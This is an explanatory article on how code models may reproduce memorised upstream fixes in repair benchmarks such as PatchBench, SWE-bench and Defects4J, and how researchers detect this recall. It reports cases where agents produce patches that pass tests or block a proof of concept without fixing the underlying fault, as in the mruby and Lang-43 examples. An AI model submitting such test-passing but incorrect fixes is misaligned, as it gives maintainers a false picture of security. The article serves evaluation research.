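# Verbatim reproduction of upstream security patches by code models in automated repair benchmarks

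## What an upstream patch is and when a match with it suggests recall

In automated program repair, a program, now usually a large language model, writes the fix for a fault in other software. When an attacker could exploit the fault, the work is called automated vulnerability repair. Researchers compare repair systems on benchmarks, and they build most of these from faults that human developers fixed some time ago, because the correct fix is already known. Those fixes are public, and language models learn from public code. A model can therefore get the same score whether it worked out the right fix from the code in front of it or reproduced a fix from its training data.

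### CVEs, commits and patches

A public vulnerability usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a shared catalogue of known security flaws. CVE-2022-1276, for example, is a memory error in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. A CVE entry describes the flaw and often links to the fix.

The fix itself sits in the project's version history. Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, which records every change as a commit: the change plus a message from the developer who made it. The change takes the form of a diff, a listing in which a minus sign marks each line removed and a plus sign each line added. Here is the core of a small bug fix in Django, a Python web framework that used to accept usernames ending in a stray line break:

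```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

"Upstream" means the original project, as opposed to the many products that copy its code. An upstream patch is the fix that the project's own developers published (many papers say "developer patch"). A benchmark's reference patch is the fix it treats as the answer, which is usually the upstream patch. In *PatchBench*, a benchmark of 213 vulnerability tasks in C and C++, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that commits labelled as security fixes do not always remove the cause of the flaw and often include unrelated changes. They dropped tasks whose patches left the cause in place and trimmed unrelated changes from the rest, so some of their reference patches differ from the upstream ones.

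### How a benchmark scores a patch

To make a task, the benchmark's builders roll a project back to a version that still has the fault. According to *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a task usually includes this faulty snapshot, the developer patch, and two groups of tests. Some tests fail on the snapshot and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and should keep passing. A security benchmark often adds a proof of concept (PoC), an input or test that triggers the vulnerability in the snapshot but should no longer do so after the patch. The model gets the snapshot and a description of the problem, such as a user's bug report or a crash log, and in some benchmarks the exact faulty line as well. The benchmark then applies the model's patch and runs the tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks from 12 Python projects, the model never sees the tests, and its patch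 must pass all of them.

A patch is plausible if it passes every test the benchmark runs, and correct if it removes the cause of the fault and keeps the behaviour the developers intended. The mruby flaw shows that a plausible patch can be far from correct. mruby compiles a Ruby program to bytecode and runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, which the virtual machine then reads. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compared the argument count with the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have.

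The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent that Shen and colleagues ran on the task (a language model that uses tools in a loop to read a repository, edit files and run tests) instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred. The check stops the PoC from causing a crash, but the compiler's mistake is still there. A similar assignment to an array still reads out of bounds, and if the first argument is a real array, the program silently computes with the wrong data. Stopping the PoC without fully fixing the bug is also common in other tasks. The best agent on PatchBench stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of tasks, but solved 59.2% when the benchmark also tried related crashing inputs and checked normal behaviour.

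Papers define a "correct" patch differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Automated Program Repair*, a review of machine-learning work in the field, Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024) found that one system's authors counted a patch as correct if it passed the tests, while others required equivalence to the original fix. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, also require equivalence to the developers' fix. Under that definition, a faithful copy of the upstream patch counts as correct however the model produced it.

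### Verbatim and near-verbatim matches

A generated patch is a verbatim match if it is identical to the upstream patch apart from trivial formatting. It is a near-verbatim match if it makes the same edit in the same place with small differences in names, messages or comments. Shen and colleagues give an example of a near-verbatim match from openexr, a library for image files. The developers had added a boundary check that prints an error. OpenAI's coding agent Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same control flow and return value, but with a new comment and a slightly different error message. Codex also changed a loop bound elsewhere, which the developers had not.

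A word-by-word comparison would rate those two patches as fairly different. CodeBLEU, an older metric for comparing snippets of code, counts shared program structure as well as shared words. Shen and colleagues adapted it into a patch-similarity metric, which measures how closely a generated patch resembles the developers' patch but not how the resemblance came about.

### How the fix gets into the training data

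A model can learn a fix without being trained on the commit that made it. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) document one of the few large code datasets whose contents are open to inspection. They took GitHub repositories from an archive dated September 2023 and kept only the latest revision of each project's main branch. If a project fixed a bug in 2019 and left the fix in place, that revision contains the repaired function as ordinary code, not marked as a repair. A model trained on that revision learns the repaired function, so if it is given the faulty 2018 version and asked for a correction, the repaired line may well be the most familiar continuation. Wu and colleagues found that most of the patches in six common bug-fixing benchmarks were present in The Stack v2.

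Some training sets also contain the change itself. Lozhkov and colleagues included pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change, with their review discussion and a diff. They kept only about 100 pull requests per repository for projects with more than 1,000, so any given fix in a large project is more likely to have entered the training data through the snapshot. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Seed-Coder*, collected 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories and trained the model to predict which files change and how, given the commit message and some surrounding files. This is close to the task in a repair benchmark, where the model gets a bug report instead of a commit message.

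A model can also learn part of an answer from prose, such as release notes. One SWE-bench task, taken from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task, which mentions the parameter and roughly dates it to Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces that knowledge to Django's release notes. Remembering the parameter's name could therefore have enabled the model to pass, even if it wrote the whole patch itself.

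Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders generally cannot check whether it included a particular fix. They usually know or can estimate the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the data. A fix published before the cutoff may have been in the data, but the model may not have retained it. In most studies, the main evidence of retention is the patch the model writes.

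### Recall or convergence

A model's patch may match the upstream patch because of recall, meaning that the model produced the fix because it was in the training data. It may also match because of convergence, meaning that the model arrived at the developers' fix independently, often because there are few sensible ways to fix the fault. Camporese and Massacci propose using Bayes' theorem to distinguish a memorizing model from a generalizing one, by looking for events that would be very unlikely if the model were working out its repairs. In its simplest form, the calculation uses three probabilities: the chance of recall before anyone looks at the patch, the chance of a match if the model recalls the fix, and the chance of a match if it does not.

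P(recall | match) = P(recall) × P(match | recall) / [P(recall) × P(match | recall) + P(no recall) × P(match | no recall)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a vulnerability's upstream patch is a one-line null check, which tests that a pointer refers to something before the program uses it. The prior chance of recall is 0.2, and a model that recalls the fix reproduces it closely enough to match 90% of the time. Solvers who have never seen the fix write the same line 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 involve recall, and 180 of those match. Of the other 800, 240 also match. Recall therefore accounts for 180 of the 420 matches, so the chance of recall after a match is about 0.43. That is roughly double the prior chance, but convergence is still more likely.

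If the upstream patch in the same example also has a distinctive comment that unaided solvers would write 0.1% of the time, and the model's patch has it word for word, the 800 attempts without recall would yield 0.8 matches on average, against 180 from recall. The chance of recall is then above 0.99.

How strongly a match suggests recall therefore depends almost entirely on how often someone without the answer would have written the same thing, which depends on what the solver could see. Wu and colleagues show a task from Flask, another Python web framework, whose bug report says that an empty name causes trouble and suggests raising a `ValueError`. The upstream patch raises a `ValueError` with the message "'name' may not be empty." The next lines of the file contain an existing check with the message "'name' may not contain a dot", so a careful solver who imitated that check could produce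 the developers' seemingly distinctive wording without ever having seen it.

OpenAI's evidence needs the same scrutiny. The company had GPT-5 write prompts to draw remembered material out of three other models, task by task, on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. It concluded that every frontier model it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. The published examples are not equally strong:

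- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the Django username fix shown above, with both changed lines exact and the right line numbers. Convergence is hardly possible here, since the prompt contained no code to reason from. In a normal benchmark run the very same patch would prove much less: the problem statement, at least as Gemini recited it, spells out the new pattern.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. The comment belongs to the lines that the upstream patch deleted, so it was in the project before the fix. The quotation is good evidence that the model had seen the old file and weaker evidence that it had seen the patch.
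- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, and it supplied the right class, the right method and a guard that also covers a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, "gold patch" being its term for the reference patch. The guard's text is exact but its position is not. The developers placed it after a step that looks for the username under another name; GPT-5.2 placed it before that step, where it would turn away some legitimate logins.

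The GPT-5.2 case probably does involve recall, given how little the prompt contained, and the recalled patch is nonetheless wrong.

The other two inputs to the formula are also questionable. The prior should be close to zero when the developers published their fix after the training cutoff, so a match on such a task suggests convergence, provided that the model could not look the answer up. (An agent with web access can download the upstream patch, which is why Shen and colleagues switched off search and browsing in their PatchBench runs.) The 90% chance that recall leads to a match is probably too high for agents. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the logic of a fix and express it differently, and that an agent's long series of edits reshapes the final diff. If recall led to a match only 30% of the time, a match on the null check would leave the chance of recall at its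 prior of 0.2. For the same reason, a patch that looks nothing like the upstream one does not rule out recall.

The two-way split is a simplification because, as the `edit_only` case suggests, a model can recall the file, the function or a name and work out the rest.

### What recall does to a score

A recalled fix can remove the vulnerability without breaking anything, and it would be useful to a maintainer whose product still contains an old copy of the faulty code. Renzullo and colleagues grant that memorization may help with bugs that duplicate ones already seen. Recalled fixes are a problem when repair scores are used, as they normally are, to predict how a system will do on new vulnerabilities, which have no published fix to recall.

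The number of recalled fixes does not by itself determine how much recall inflates that forecast. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by recall (invented numbers again), its score without recall could be anywhere from 40 to 60. It would be 40 if the model could have solved none of those 20 unaided, and 60 if it could have solved them all. Subtracting every recalled fix therefore gives a lower bound on the score without recall, and finding the true figure requires a test in which recall cannot help.

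*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) tests LoopRepair, a vulnerability-repair system, on five vulnerabilities fixed after the release of a GPT-4o mini model. None had a published link to a developer patch, so the evaluation counted only plausible patches. LoopRepair repaired some of them, and the paper concludes that data leakage has no significant effect on its performance. Five vulnerabilities are enough to show that the system can fix something it has not seen, but far too few to estimate how much of its main score came from recall.

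## Defects4J: counting fixes identical to the developer's

Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, first released in 2014. Each entry has the faulty version of the code, the developers' fixed version and tests that expose the bug. Version 1.2 covers 391 bugs from six projects, and version 2.0 added 438 more. Each bug is named by its project and a number, so Math-69 is a bug in Apache Commons Math. Repair papers often use only the bugs that the developers fixed inside a single function. Version 1.2 has 255 of these, and the later additions include 228.

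Defects4J is old and popular, which is reason to suspect that models recall its fixes. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) searched The Stack for the repositories behind five benchmarks. They found 80% of Defects4J's repositories in each of three versions of the dataset. For GitBug-Java, a benchmark of recent bugs published in 2023, they found 39% in the newest version. Many researchers ignored the problem at first. The review by Renzullo and colleagues includes five papers that used large language models for repair without considering leakage.

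Researchers still use Defects4J, but they may add a second test to deal with recall. *CausalRepair* (2026) adds rewritten versions of the bugs, and *MultiFixer* (2026) adds vulnerabilities from 2022 and later. The first defence, used in papers from 2022 to 2024, was simpler. Researchers counted how many of their correct patches were identical to the developers' and argued that the rest could not be recall. The models they used are now obsolete, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the weaknesses of the argument do not depend on the model.

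### What the papers counted

*Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Xia, Wei and Zhang, 2022) tested nine language models on Defects4J 1.2 and other benchmarks. A model had to rewrite the whole faulty function, fill a gap where the faulty lines had been, or write one replacement line, with 200 tries per bug in each setting. Xia, Wei and Zhang inspected every plausible patch by hand and accepted those equivalent to the developers' fix. Together, the models fixed 109 of the 255 single-function bugs.

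To check for leakage, Xia and colleagues examined 354 "individual bug fixes" and found that 234 (66%) included a correct patch that differed from the developers'. A bug counts once for each model and setting that fixed it; counted this way, the paper's result tables add up to 354. Most correct patches for single-line bugs were identical to the developers', which Xia and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of those fixes. Without the single-line cases, the share with a differing patch rises to 196 of 255 (77%). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 single-line fixes, of which only 38 included a differing patch. For the other 61, the model produced no correct patch other than the developers' own.

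Some of the nine models had public training data, which could be searched for the fixed functions. These models produced 128 fixes. For 48 of them, the only correct patch was identical to the developers', and the training data contained the fixed function for 20 of those 48. The paper reports this as 15% (20 of 128) and concludes that most of the fixes do not simply come from memorization. However, the search covered only the 48, where the rate was 42%, and did not check whether the training data also contained the developers' version for the other 80. Codex, which fixed 99 of the 109 bugs by itself, was excluded because OpenAI had not released its training data.

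Two later papers made similar checks using different criteria. *ThinkRepair* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and reports back which tests its patch failed. It fixed 98 of the 255 bugs, and 24 of those patches "lexically" matched the developers'. The paper does not define a lexical match, so it is unclear whether a changed comment or line break would have disqualified a patch.

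Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Automated Program Repair by Combining Large Language Models and Program Analysis*, checked whether the patched code was in the model's training data rather than whether it matched the developers' patch. Their system, GiantRepair, keeps the structure of a model's patch and tries variables and method calls from the project in place of the model's. With the open model StarCoder, it produced 109 correct patches across both versions of Defects4J. The patched code for 23 of these was in StarCoder's training data, and the researchers credit the other 86 to the abilities of StarCoder and their own method.

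They call the lookup a manual analysis and do not describe how they searched. If they searched for the exact text of GiantRepair's patch, they would have missed developers' fixes that were worded differently. The result is also low given that 80% of Defects4J repositories are in The Stack, the source of StarCoder's training data. Some fixes are probably missing from The Stack, since a project may have rewritten a fixed function before The Stack copied it. But an incomplete search would also lower the result, so 23 is best read as a minimum.

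### Why a different patch can still be recall

One problem is that the model gets 200 tries at each bug. If it produces the developers' patch verbatim in one try and a reworded version in another, the bug counts among the 234 with a differing patch. The remaining 34% is therefore the share of fixed bugs for which the model produced only the developers' patch. The share for which it produced that patch at least once is more relevant to recall and could be much higher.

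The differences can also be tiny. The faulty function in Math-69 computes p-values for a t-test and loses precision in extreme cases. Yin and colleagues use it as their example of a patch that does not match lexically:

```
// developers' fix (t is already an absolute value)
out[i][j] = 2 * tDistribution.cumulativeProbability(-t);
// ThinkRepair's fix
out[i][j] = 2 * tDistribution.cumulativeProbability(-Math.abs(t));
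```

ThinkRepair's fix is the same as the developers', except that the developers take the absolute value one line earlier. ThinkRepair's first attempt left out the absolute value, and the system added it after a test failed. A model that had memorized the developers' formula could easily have produced this patch after such feedback.

The Math-69 fix need not be recall, because doubling the tail probability is the textbook way to get a two-sided p-value. Codex fixed the same bug in Xia and colleagues' experiments, and they attribute the fix to the many descriptions of t-tests in its training text. Recall and general knowledge of statistics explain the patch about equally well, so its absence from the 24 matches should not count as evidence against recall.

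A model may also have memorized a later version of the code. If a project fixed a bug in 2010 and tidied up the function in 2015, a snapshot from 2020 contains only the tidied version. If a model reproduced that version from memory, a comparison with the 2010 patch would still classify it as different.

### Why an identical patch may not be recall

For 28 of the 48 fixes where the model produced only the developers' patch, Xia and colleagues did not find the fixed function in the training data. Even if their search missed some copies, models probably arrive at the developers' exact fix on their own fairly often, at least for small bugs.

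One of the paper's examples shows how an unaided model could find the right fix. A function called `areEqual` lacked a check for whether its two inputs are the same object. The function's name and its other comparisons make the missing line easy to guess, and the paper reports similar checks in several unrelated projects in The Pile, a public training dataset. A model that had seen functions of this kind could therefore write the line without having seen this particular fix.

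Older systems also show that many Defects4J bugs can be fixed without recalling the developer's patch. Renzullo and colleagues describe one such system, CURE, whose language model was trained on Java projects rolled back to before 2006 because the benchmark bugs date from 2007 onward. CURE fixed 52 of the 255 bugs, though it was given the exact faulty line and could try up to 10,000 patches per bug.

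The match counts have no baseline for how often the same system would write the developers' exact patch for a bug it cannot have seen. Yin and colleagues came close to measuring this. They collected 44 single-function bugs that developers had fixed after October 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data had already ended, and ThinkRepair fixed 19 of them. If about five of those 19 patches also matched the developers' lexically, the match rate would be the same as on Defects4J, and recall would not be needed to explain the 24 matches there. The paper does not report how many matched.

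The success rates on new bugs are better evidence than the match counts. ThinkRepair with GPT-3.5 fixed 43% of the new bugs and 38% of those in Defects4J 1.2. With DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with a later cutoff, it fixed 10 of 29 newer bugs (34%) and 25% of those in Defects4J. If recall had greatly inflated the Defects4J scores, the rates on new bugs should have been lower. The new bugs could have been easier, but AlphaRepair, an older system, did slightly worse on the 44 new bugs (20%) than on Defects4J (26%).

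Li and colleagues ran a similar check on bugs from projects outside StarCoder's training data. Only 34 of the 250 projects in the benchmark they used were absent from the data, and GiantRepair fixed 10 of the 51 suitable bugs in those projects (20%), compared with 23% on Defects4J. All these samples are small. With 44 bugs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so a moderate amount of recall could go undetected.

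Both Yin and colleagues and *MultiFixer* also argue from relative performance. GPT-3.5 fixed 52 bugs with a plain prompt and 98 with ThinkRepair. Because the model was the same, memory alone should not explain the difference. This reasonably defends the method's advantage over the plain prompt, but it does not show that the extra 46 fixes are free of recall. Better examples and repeated feedback could also help a model retrieve a fix it had not produced at first.

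### Measuring how familiar the code is

Ramos and colleagues measured how well each model could predict the fixed files in a benchmark, without asking it to repair anything. They reasoned that a model would be unusually good at predicting text it had seen many times.

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an existing file uses the probabilities of the tokens that are actually there. If the file has n tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the code before it, then

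NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a line has three tokens, `return`, `text` and `;`. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has an NLL of about 0.13 on that line. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the NLL is about 0.71. A lower NLL means the text is more predictable to the model, and zero would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1.

N-gram accuracy is a stricter test of the same thing. Ramos and colleagues picked starting points spread across a file, gave the model the code before each one, and had it write the next five tokens (a 5-gram). The 5-gram accuracy is the share of starting points where all five tokens are exactly right. Tiny differences count as failures. For example, Llama 3.1 missed one 5-gram only because it put a line break after an opening bracket.

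The study covered nine open models and the fixed files from five benchmarks. For comparison, the authors took 250 Java files and 250 Python files from GitHub repositories created in 2024, after filtering out repositories that overlapped with older code. Here are the results of five models on the Java code, with NLL first and 5-gram accuracy second:

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code |
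|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 / 82% | 0.58 / 55% | 0.85 / 48% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 / 64% | 0.48 / 58% | 0.77 / 53% |
| StarCoder 2 7B | 0.58 / 51% | 0.66 / 47% | 0.85 / 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 / 64% | 0.56 / 53% | 0.90 / 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 / 51% | 0.67 / 45% | 1.03 / 41% |

The result for codegen-multi, a model from 2022, is hard to explain without memorization. Its NLL of 0.15 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% per token, compared with 43% on new Java code. The model was also given the first part of the fixed file for Lang-39, a bug in a function that replaces several strings at once. It continued with the developers' code verbatim, including the comment "assume 3 matches", which is very unlikely to be written independently.

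The evidence on the other models is more mixed. Ramos and colleagues describe Defects4J as having the lowest NLL for every model, but in their full results CodeLlama, StarCoder 2 and Mistral have slightly lower values on BugsC++, a benchmark of C++ bugs. They see only limited signs of leakage in Llama 3.1, partly because the 70B version's NLL on GitBug-Java is just 1.27 times that on Defects4J. Its NLL on the new Java code is almost twice that on Defects4J. Both comparisons are imperfect, because The Stack contains a good part of GitBug-Java's repositories and, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, the new repositories may differ in kind from the models' training data.

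### Familiar code and remembered fixes

Even for codegen-multi, a low NLL on a fixed file does not show that the model has memorized the fix. Most bug fixes change only a few lines, so the fixed and faulty files are nearly identical. For example, if the fix accounts for 10 tokens in a 1,000-token file, a model that has memorized only the faulty version might average an NLL of 0.15 on the 990 shared tokens and 2.0 on the 10 new ones. Its average for the whole fixed file would be about 0.17, which suggests memorization as strongly as 0.15 does.

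Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they rely on trends across benchmarks more than on absolute values. That does not solve the problem, since a model could be more familiar with the Defects4J projects than with others without having learned a single fix. Their better reply is that they saw several models output fixed files verbatim. In Lang-39, the developers' fix is a check that skips missing entries:

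```
+ if (searchList[i] == null || replacementList[i] == null) {
+     continue;
+ }
```

The comment about three matches was in the file before the fix, so reproducing it shows only that codegen-multi had memorized some version of the function. The model also reproduced the null check, which suggests that it had learned the fixed version.

Low NLL can also be a sign of ordinary, well-written code. Xia and colleagues calculated the same average, which they call mean entropy, for the patches their models generated. When Codex wrote single-line fixes for Defects4J, its correct patches averaged 0.19 and those that failed the tests averaged 0.57. On the Python version of QuixBugs, a set of small classic algorithms with bugs in them, the corresponding averages were 0.18 and 0.60. Xia and colleagues argue that QuixBugs was not in the training data, although correct versions of classic algorithms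 are widely available online. Either way, a correct fix tends to be more predictable than a wrong one, and a model may assign a fairly high probability to a fix it has never seen.

Finally, predicting a file is a different task from repairing it. In the Lang-39 test, the model received the code up to the loop that contains the fix and continued from there. In a typical repair run, it receives the whole faulty function, which it may also have memorized, and an instruction to change it. Ramos and colleagues also tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they note that later training can erase some of what a model has memorized. Most of the ThinkRepair results come from GPT-3.5, an instruction-following model with undisclosed training data. The NLL results make it likely that such a model was trained on the Defects4J projects, but they cannot show which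 of its 98 fixes, if any, came from memorization.

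## Defects4J with rewritten code: does the old fix still come out?

Counting identical patches is a poor measure of recall when the model sees exactly the code that the developers fixed. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the code first, which they do in two ways. Recall would produce different results in each.

*CausalRepair* describes Lang-61, a Defects4J bug in a search method. The method calculates where to stop from the capacity of a text buffer instead of the length of its current contents, so it finds text that the program has already deleted. The developers fixed this with `int len = size - strLen + 1;`, which suits a loop that runs while `i < len`.

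Suppose a tester changes the loop to run while `i <= len`. The bug is still there, but the right fix is now `size - strLen`, and the developers' `+ 1` would make the search read one character too far. A model that still writes `+ 1` may be recalling the published fix.

Alternatively, the tester could rewrite the code without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming `len` or turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop. The developers' fix still works once its names are changed to match. If the model relied on recognizing the original code, its success rate should fall.

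### Recall as a hypothesis test

In *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025) prompted models to recall answers from their training data. For over 78% of the bugs the models corrected, the output was identical to the developers' fix. Kong, Xie and Shangqing Liu then framed memorization detection as a hypothesis test, which they presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2025.

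The null hypothesis is that the model has not memorized the fix. The researcher picks an event E that would be very unlikely if that were true:

P(E | fix not memorized) ≤ α, where α is a small number such as 0.05

If E happens, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the model has probably memorized the fix. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The probability on the left plays the same role as P(match | no recall) in the earlier Bayesian calculation, but the test doesn't require a prior.

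Kong, Xie and Liu tested GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-7B and other models on Defects4J and on GitBug-Java, whose bugs are recent enough that the models were probably not trained on them.

- **Matching the ground truth.** E is an exact match between the model's correct patch and the developers' patch. On Defects4J, this happened for 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7B's.
- **Reassessment after heavy mutation.** The researchers changed the faulty code so much that the original fix should no longer come out. E is the model producing it anyway. This happened for 81.82% of bugs with GPT-3.5 and 88.24% with CodeLlama-7B.

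An exact match is often weak evidence that a model memorized a fix, since the model can arrive at a short fix independently. The match rate also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Yin and colleagues, who also used GPT-3.5, counted only 24 lexical matches among ThinkRepair's 98 fixes. Different prompts and definitions of a match could both contribute to that gap.

The mutation test is much better, because a model working from the code has a reason not to write the old fix. How much better depends on the mutation. In the Lang-61 example, a solver who had never seen the fix might still write `+ 1`, since off-by-one mistakes are common. If the old fix were a null check, it might still make sense after almost any change. But if the mutations do rule out the old fix, occasional mistakes cannot plausibly explain rates above 80%.

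Kong, Xie and Liu criticize earlier detection methods on the same grounds, arguing that the events those methods treat as signs of memorization may not be rare without it. Most of the methods had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random memorized case above a random non-memorized one. Calculating it requires knowing which cases are memorized, but the researchers say no ground truth exists for this, so their figures are only as reliable as the labels used instead.

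### Nine rewrites and seven models

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, took the behaviour-preserving route. "Metamorphic testing" here means changing the form of an input in a way that should not affect the result. They rewrote single-function bugs from Defects4J and GitBug-Java in up to nine ways:

- giving functions, parameters and local variables new names, with synonyms from GPT-4o mini;
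- turning `for` loops into `while` loops;
- negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches;
- replacing `else if` with an `if` nested inside an `else`;
- swapping the two sides of `==` or of comparisons such as `>`;
- expanding `i++` to `i += 1`.

Each prompt contained the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the error trace. De Koning and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on the original code and ten times on the rewritten code. The three commercial models could offer five patches per run, and the open models could offer one. A run succeeded if at least one patch passed all the tests, so the study measured whether patches were plausible, not whether they were correct.

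These are the average success rates on Defects4J. Each row includes only the bugs that the model solved at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
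| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

All seven falls are statistically significant, but the way the researchers selected the bugs exaggerates some of them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each bug in any one run. The bugs it solves at least once in ten runs will show an average success rate of about 12.5% in those runs. If the researchers ran the same code again, the rate would go back to 5%, a fall of 7.5 points without any rewriting. StarCoder2's result looks very much like this.

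Selection matters less for the commercial models, which solve most of their bugs repeatedly. *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (De Koning, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, averaged success rates over all 401 Defects4J bugs, including unsolved ones. The averages fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 4.1 for Claude. These are falls of 5 to 10% relative to the original success rates, about the same as those in the table.

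On GitBug-Java, the rewrites made no clear difference. Claude's success rate rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o mini's fell by 8.7, a drop that was not statistically significant. This is the study's best evidence for recall, because any difficulty the rewrites add should also affect code the model hasn't seen.

The evidence is still weak. The three models solved only 37, 17 and 15 of the GitBug-Java bugs, so a fall of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. The models may also have seen these bugs in training. De Koning and colleagues at one point describe the bugs as later than the models' cutoffs, but the dates they give are January to October 2023 for the bugs and October or November 2023 for the cutoffs.

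### Lang-43, line by line

De Koning's thesis looks closely at Lang-43, a bug in a method that reads quoted text from a message template. Two single quotes in a row stand for one literal quote. When the method meets one of these, it adds a quote to the output and returns, but it does not move the reading position forward. Its caller then finds the same quote and calls the method again, until the program runs out of memory. The developers fixed this with one new line:

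```
  if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
+     next(pos);
      return appendTo == null ? null : appendTo.append(QUOTE);
  }
```

The main changes in the rewritten version were as follows:

| Original | Rewritten | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| `appendQuotedString` | `appendEscapedString` | function name |
| `c[start] == QUOTE` | `QUOTE == c[beginning]` | variable name, order of the two sides |
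| `appendTo == null` | `null == resultBuffer` | parameter name, order of the two sides |
| `for (…; i < pattern.length(); i++)` | `while (template.length() > index)` | loop type, names, order of the two sides |
| `continue;` | `index += 1; continue;` | explicit step, which the `for` loop took automatically |
| `next(pos);` (later in the method) | `next(position);` | parameter name |

The developers' fix also works in the rewritten code, where it becomes `next(position);` in the same place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in seven of ten runs on the original code and in none on the rewritten code.

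In all 20 runs, Claude blamed the wrong part of the method, claiming that a loop variable fell out of step with the reading position. In six of the runs on the original code, it nevertheless added the missing step to the `if` block without explaining why, using either `next(pos);` or an equivalent call that sets the position directly. On the rewritten code, it edited that block only once. De Koning concludes that Claude had memorized the solution, and adds that a human reviewer would have rejected all of these patches even though they passed the tests.

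When a model writes a correct line that its own reasoning does not support, recall is a good explanation. But the original method also contains a hint. Further down, where it handles a closing quote, it calls `next(pos);` immediately before a very similar `return` statement. A model could copy that pattern into the faulty block without having seen the fix. The rewritten method contains the same hint, but its less familiar wording may have made the similarity harder to spot.

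Lang-43 is also a hand-picked case. Claude did significantly worse on ten rewritten Defects4J bugs and significantly better on three. With about 400 bugs tested, some differences of that size would arise by chance.

### Do familiar bugs suffer more?

If the falls come from lost recall, they should be largest for the code that the model knows best. De Koning and colleagues tested this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original files, which Ramos and colleagues had used to measure predictability. They could calculate it only for the four open models, whose token probabilities are accessible.

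Among the more familiar half of the bugs, lower NLL went with larger falls. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.40 for StarCoder2, 0.30 for Gemma, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama. These values are small to medium, although the paper's abstract calls the correlation strong. StarCoder2's is not statistically significant, and Llama's and Mistral's only just are. In the earlier thesis, only Gemma's was significant.

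The correlation could also arise without any recall. If a model solves a bug in every run, its success rate on that bug can only fall, while a success rate of one in ten can fall by at most ten percentage points. De Koning and colleagues found the largest falls among the bugs that were originally easiest. Predictable code is probably easier to repair, so bugs with a low NLL may show larger falls because they start with higher success rates. A fairer test would compare familiar and unfamiliar bugs with the same original success rate.

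For Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, the drops in success rate grew again among the least familiar bugs. De Koning and colleagues suggest that models have low confidence on unfamiliar code, so small changes alter their answers. This explanation is reasonable, but it means rewriting can lower success rates where recall is least likely.

### What a high score on Defects4J-Trans can show

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, created Defects4J-Trans, a set of behaviour-preserving rewrites of 483 single-function bugs from Defects4J, and tested 11 models on it. Other researchers now use the set to defend their repair systems against the charge of memorization, as in *CausalRepair* and *DynaFix* (2025).

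CausalRepair gives the model a trimmed version of the failing test and the lines of code that led to the failure, then reports failed attempts back to the model. The paper compares it with an earlier system, ReinFix, and with DeepSeek-V3 on its own. Both systems also used DeepSeek-V3, and the figures are for patches that human reviewers judged correct.

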